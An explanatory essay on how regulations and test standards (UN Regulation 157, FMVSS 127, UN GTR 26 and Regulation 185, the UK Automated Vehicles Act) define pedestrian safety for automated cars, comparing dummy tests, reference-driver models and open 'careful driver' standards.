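UN Regulation No. 157 took effect in January 2021 and covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without a person steering. One clause requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in front of it. The original version limited these systems to 60 km/h, and the clause applied at every speed up to that maximum. As a formula, it is roughly:

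for all v ≤ 60 km/h, u ≤ 5 km/h and |e| ≤ 0.2 m: unobstructed → G ( distance > 0 )

Here v is the car's speed, u is the pedestrian's speed across the road, and e is the distance between the expected point of impact and the car's centre line. "Unobstructed" means that nothing blocks the car's view of the pedestrian.

A car that takes half a second to respond and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 31.5 m to stop from 60 km/h, so it must start responding 1.9 seconds before the expected impact. At that moment, a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is still 2.6 m from the centre line of the car's path, or 1.7 m outside the path if the car is 1.8 m wide. The car therefore has to respond before the pedestrian steps in front of it, which it couldn't do if a parked van hid them until the last metre.

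The clause leaves out many difficult pedestrian cases, such as a runner or a person the car would hit with its corner, as happened in Santa Monica. Regulation 157 also allows these systems to operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned. A pedestrian clause matters much more for robotaxis in a city, but the regulation does not apply to robotaxis.

The same regulation has an open-ended requirement that the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It uses a mathematical model of a careful driver to determine what is preventable.

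### The dummy on the test track

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127 in May 2024. It requires automatic emergency braking in new cars and light trucks, most of which have human drivers. In the pedestrian tests, the car must not touch the dummy.

| What the dummy does | Speed of the car | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walks across from the right | 10–60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
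| Adult runs across from the left | 10–60 km/h | Daylight |
| Child runs out from behind parked cars | 10–50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult stands in the lane | 10–55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walks along the lane, away from the car | 10–65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

The tests in darkness cover both low and high beams. In two further tests, the car drives over a steel plate and between parked cars. These tests limit unnecessary braking, because a car that braked for everything would otherwise pass.

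As published in 2024, the standard gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation challenged it in court in January 2025, so the deadline was not necessarily final.

These tests avoid the grounding problem that Salay and Czarnecki described. The pedestrian is a manufactured object whose size, shape and reflectivity follow an international standard, so nobody has to define a leg in terms of pixels. The testers also know the ground truth, and the requirement applies to the whole car, whichever part fails.

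### What a car that passes has not shown

The tests are precise because they replace people with two sizes of dummy. A car can pass without ever encountering a wheelchair user, someone lying on the road or someone pushing a bicycle. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle in Tempe, and the Uber car was travelling at about 72 km/h, faster than in any of the pedestrian tests, so passing them would have been little evidence that the car could avoid her.

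A manufacturer can also train its detector on the standard dummies. A system tuned to them could reject people who look unfamiliar, as SMIRK's anomaly detector did with the construction worker.

Even for the dummy, a few successful runs prove little about reliability. If a car stops in time in 20 independent runs under the same conditions, the testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that it would fail less than about 14% of the time. The standard covers every speed in the ranges above, but testers can check only some of them.

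The standard is meant only to set a minimum for all new cars. It does that well, and a car that hits the dummy has clearly failed. However, passing the test does not prove that a car can drive itself safely among pedestrians.

### What the UN rules require in words

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two parallel sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists them as Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Unlike Regulation 157, they cover the entire driving task, wherever the manufacturer designs the system to operate.

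A working party had approved the draft in January. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, its central principle is that an automated driving system (ADS) must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, quotes more specific requirements from the draft:

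- "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision"
- The ADS must detect and respond to objects and events that matter for the driving task.
- "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity"

None of these contains a number, and Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements at all.

The first requirement, like RSS, covers only collisions that the car "causes", so a car does not violate it when someone walks into its door, though it would violate the naive formula. RSS defines responsibility through distances and accelerations, whereas the UN wording leaves investigators to decide what caused a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that the ban is absolute and makes no allowance for blocked sensors, unpredictable people or stopping distances. This objection seems partly mistaken, because a car that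 could not have stopped would not usually count as the cause. The objection is stronger for blocked sensors, since a car that drives too fast past a parked van arguably causes the collision if it hits a child hidden behind the van.

The third requirement covers unavoidable collisions, for which neither RSS nor Uber's software required hard braking. But the phrase "aim to" is weak, and the requirement doesn't specify how much slower the impact must be.

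The draft also requires the car to remain stationary after a collision "unless directed by a road safety agent", as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. This is close to the rule that would have prevented the Cruise robotaxi from dragging a pedestrian, but here a person decides when the road is clear instead of the car. The Alliance objects that such a person may take a long time to arrive in many parts of the United States, though the Cruise case is a reason to accept that wait.

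### Do insects count as road users?

The negotiators also had to decide who the rules protect. In May 2026, an expert from the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026) reproduces the record of the discussion. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects. Others noted that an annex already describes animals' behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. The negotiators postponed the decision to a later meeting.

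This legal text raises the same problem as defining a pedestrian. If the definition includes every animal, the requirement is impossible to meet, but excluding all animals would leave out a horse on a country road. An engineer would probably use a list of species or a minimum size, but somebody would have to choose the species or the size.

The draft requires a car to obey the traffic law of its "area of operation". According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed that phrase in October 2026 among the terms still undefined. The UK also found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them.

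### The safety case as a legal duty

The UN rules require a safety case from the manufacturer, rather than a set test for each requirement. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk under the conditions it was designed for. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists simulation, track tests and real-world tests as the sources of evidence. SMIRK's developers published a small safety case. Manufacturers must also operate an audited safety management system, monitor their cars after sale, and report dangerous events.

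For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car does not cause collisions with pedestrians at crossings. It could divide this into claims about how early the detector finds people, how quickly the planner reacts and how hard the car brakes in rain, and provide evidence for each. A perception contract fits well into such an argument, which could also include the motion rules and their parameters.

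However, the law does not require any of these formulas, and a safety case can be vague. It can also contain mistakes that its developers overlook, such as the mismatch between one of SMIRK's written limits and the limit in the test. Outsiders can find that mismatch because SMIRK's whole safety case is public, but carmakers will usually want to keep much of theirs confidential.

Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, therefore asked NHTSA to require independent assessment if it adopts this approach, so that safety cases do not become "unreviewed self-attestations". The UN rules let authorities review the safety case and order confirmatory tests. The effect of these powers will depend on whether the authority has staff who can follow an argument about, say, correlated detection errors.

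### When the two instruments take effect

The two instruments have similar contents but different legal effects, because they belong to separate international agreements.

| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1998 | 1958 |
| Status | Established by the vote on 24 June 2026 | Expected to enter into force around 30 January 2027 |
| Effect on carmakers | None until a country puts it into national law | Countries that apply it can approve vehicles under it |
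| Approval valid in other countries | No | Yes |

The UN notified governments of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object within six months, it counts as adopted and enters into force the same day (United Nations, 2026). The vote alone establishes the GTR, and each country then begins its own process, as NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains. The United States, China and Canada voted for the GTR but do not belong to the 1958 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. American robotaxis therefore do not have to meet either set of rules unless US law changes.

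A guidance document will explain how manufacturers and authorities should interpret both texts. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption, about two months after Regulation 185 should take effect.

### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses an open standard. A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The Act defines "safely" as "to an acceptably safe standard" and "legally" as "with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction". The second definition is more realistic than requiring the vehicle to obey every traffic rule, but it still needs a number for the acceptable risk.

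The Act leaves the details to a statement of safety principles, which the government must prepare after consultation. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain are safer with these vehicles than without them. In June 2025, the government was still collecting evidence for the statement and planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

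Self-driving cars could meet one of the two aims without meeting the other. Suppose they prevented 100 deaths a year among car occupants but caused 20 more among pedestrians. The roads would be safer overall, but a pedestrian could reasonably object that the cars were less careful around people on foot than a good driver is. A useful statement of principles would have to specify whether the comparison applies to each group of road users or only to the total.

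In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance to clarify the similar phrase in the UN rules, "competent and careful". Under the proposal, each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies this level. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises the proposal, which allows different methods, including comparison with a reference driver and an approach based on behaviour. Two manufacturers could therefore define "competent and careful" differently.

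### A careful driver with a reaction time

A reference driver is a formula for how a careful person would respond. In the best-known one in Regulation 157, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. The braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s². If this driver could have avoided a collision, the automated car must avoid it too.

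A later version of the regulation includes a second model, which rates how unsafe the situation is on a continuous scale and starts braking gently as danger develops, before there is an emergency. Both models cover other vehicles that cut in, brake hard, or change lanes and reveal a stopped car, but neither describes how a careful driver responds to a pedestrian.

The first model's numbers can still illustrate a crossing. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead of a car, and the driver can recognise the danger at that moment. For two speeds, the table compares this driver with software that responds in half a second and uses the same brakes.

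| Distance travelled | Model driver, 50 km/h | Software, 50 km/h | Model driver, 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before braking starts | 16 m | 7 m | 13 m |
| While braking builds up | 8 m | 8 m | 6 m |
| At full braking | 9 m | 9 m | 5 m |
| Total | 33 m | 24 m | 24 m |

A model driver travelling at 50 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h, if the pedestrian is still in the way. The software stops the car just in time, as does the model driver travelling at 40 km/h. By this standard, the collision was not preventable from 50 km/h, so an automated car that also hit the pedestrian at 39 km/h would have performed as well as a careful driver.

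But a careful driver might not have been doing 50 km/h. The model takes the starting speed as given and calculates only the reaction. Driving 10 km/h slower saves as much distance here as replacing the human with the faster software. A formula for careful driving near pedestrians would need to specify the approach speed as well as the reaction time. The right speed depends on parked cars, schools and the other circumstances that RSS's assumptions about hidden people are meant to capture.

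### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has developed a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict"), whose reaction time varies with the situation. The model starts with an expectation, such as that a person on the sidewalk will stay there, and reacts once enough evidence has accumulated against it. Evidence builds faster when a child sprints into the road than when a pedestrian drifts slowly towards the kerb, so the model reacts faster to the child. Researchers fitted the timing to recordings of human drivers in real conflicts.

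This is more realistic than a fixed 1.15 seconds, but somebody has to decide when the surprising event began and when its meaning became clear. That judgement can change the result by several tenths of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 m in each tenth.

In 2022, Waymo reported simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In the role of the driver who had to respond, the NIEON driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The benchmark is demanding in one respect, because the NIEON driver always watches the right place, which no real driver does. However, Waymo built both the benchmark and the car, and the results depend on how accurately its researchers reconstructed the crashes. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision also relied on its own model of an attentive driver.

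### Should the standard stay open?

The best argument for open standards is that nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance. No dummy test would have revealed that Cruise's car could drag someone after a collision, or that Waymo's cars would drive past stopped school buses. Requirements to avoid causing collisions and to obey traffic rules cover even situations that nobody foresaw. An open standard can also become stricter as the technology improves, without being renegotiated.

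Setting a required number too early could also do harm. If a regulator required a detection rate of 93%, manufacturers might optimise for that figure even though the distribution of the misses matters more. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation makes a similar argument about comparing self-driving cars with human drivers. It says a measurable benchmark for human driving is still an active area of research, and it wants regulators to develop tests for specific scenarios instead of relying on that comparison.

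Consumer Reports likes the careful-driver comparison more than the carmakers do, but agrees that it is insufficient without objective criteria. The complaint deserves to be taken seriously because a consumer group and the carmakers share it. Neither an engineer nor an inspector can tell from "competent and careful" whether a car may pass a queue outside a school at 17 mph. In practice, the manufacturer picks a number and defends it in a document that the public may never see. IEEE 2846 has the same weakness because it also leaves the values to developers.

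Under the 1958 agreement, countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals without further checks, according to CTV News. If one authority accepts a lenient interpretation of "careful driver", cars built to it can be sold in the other countries. Common interpretations of an open standard therefore matter more when approvals cross borders, but the guidance document is not yet final.

Regulators can combine an open duty with exact tests, which seems better than choosing one. The duty would cover unforeseen cases, while the tests would set a minimum for common ones, such as a child running out between parked cars. China has announced a national regulation that follows the GTR draft but adds "more detailed provisions", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Surveys suggest that the public would accept exact tests. In one by Consumer Reports, 59% of American adults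 strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that self-driving cars detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

European Commission researchers are also looking for measurements that could support the open standard once cars are on the road. They tested simple indicators on driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the road user ahead identified the crash about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such indicators could reveal risky behaviour before anyone is hurt, but they don't determine how much risk is unreasonable.

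End-to-end networks make exact tests more attractive. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group examine whether these systems need separate requirements, because it is hard to see how they reach decisions or to find the cause of an accident. A safety case that goes step by step from the detector to the planner to the brakes is difficult to write for a car with no separate detector. A track test works for any design, because testers only have to observe whether the car touches the dummy.
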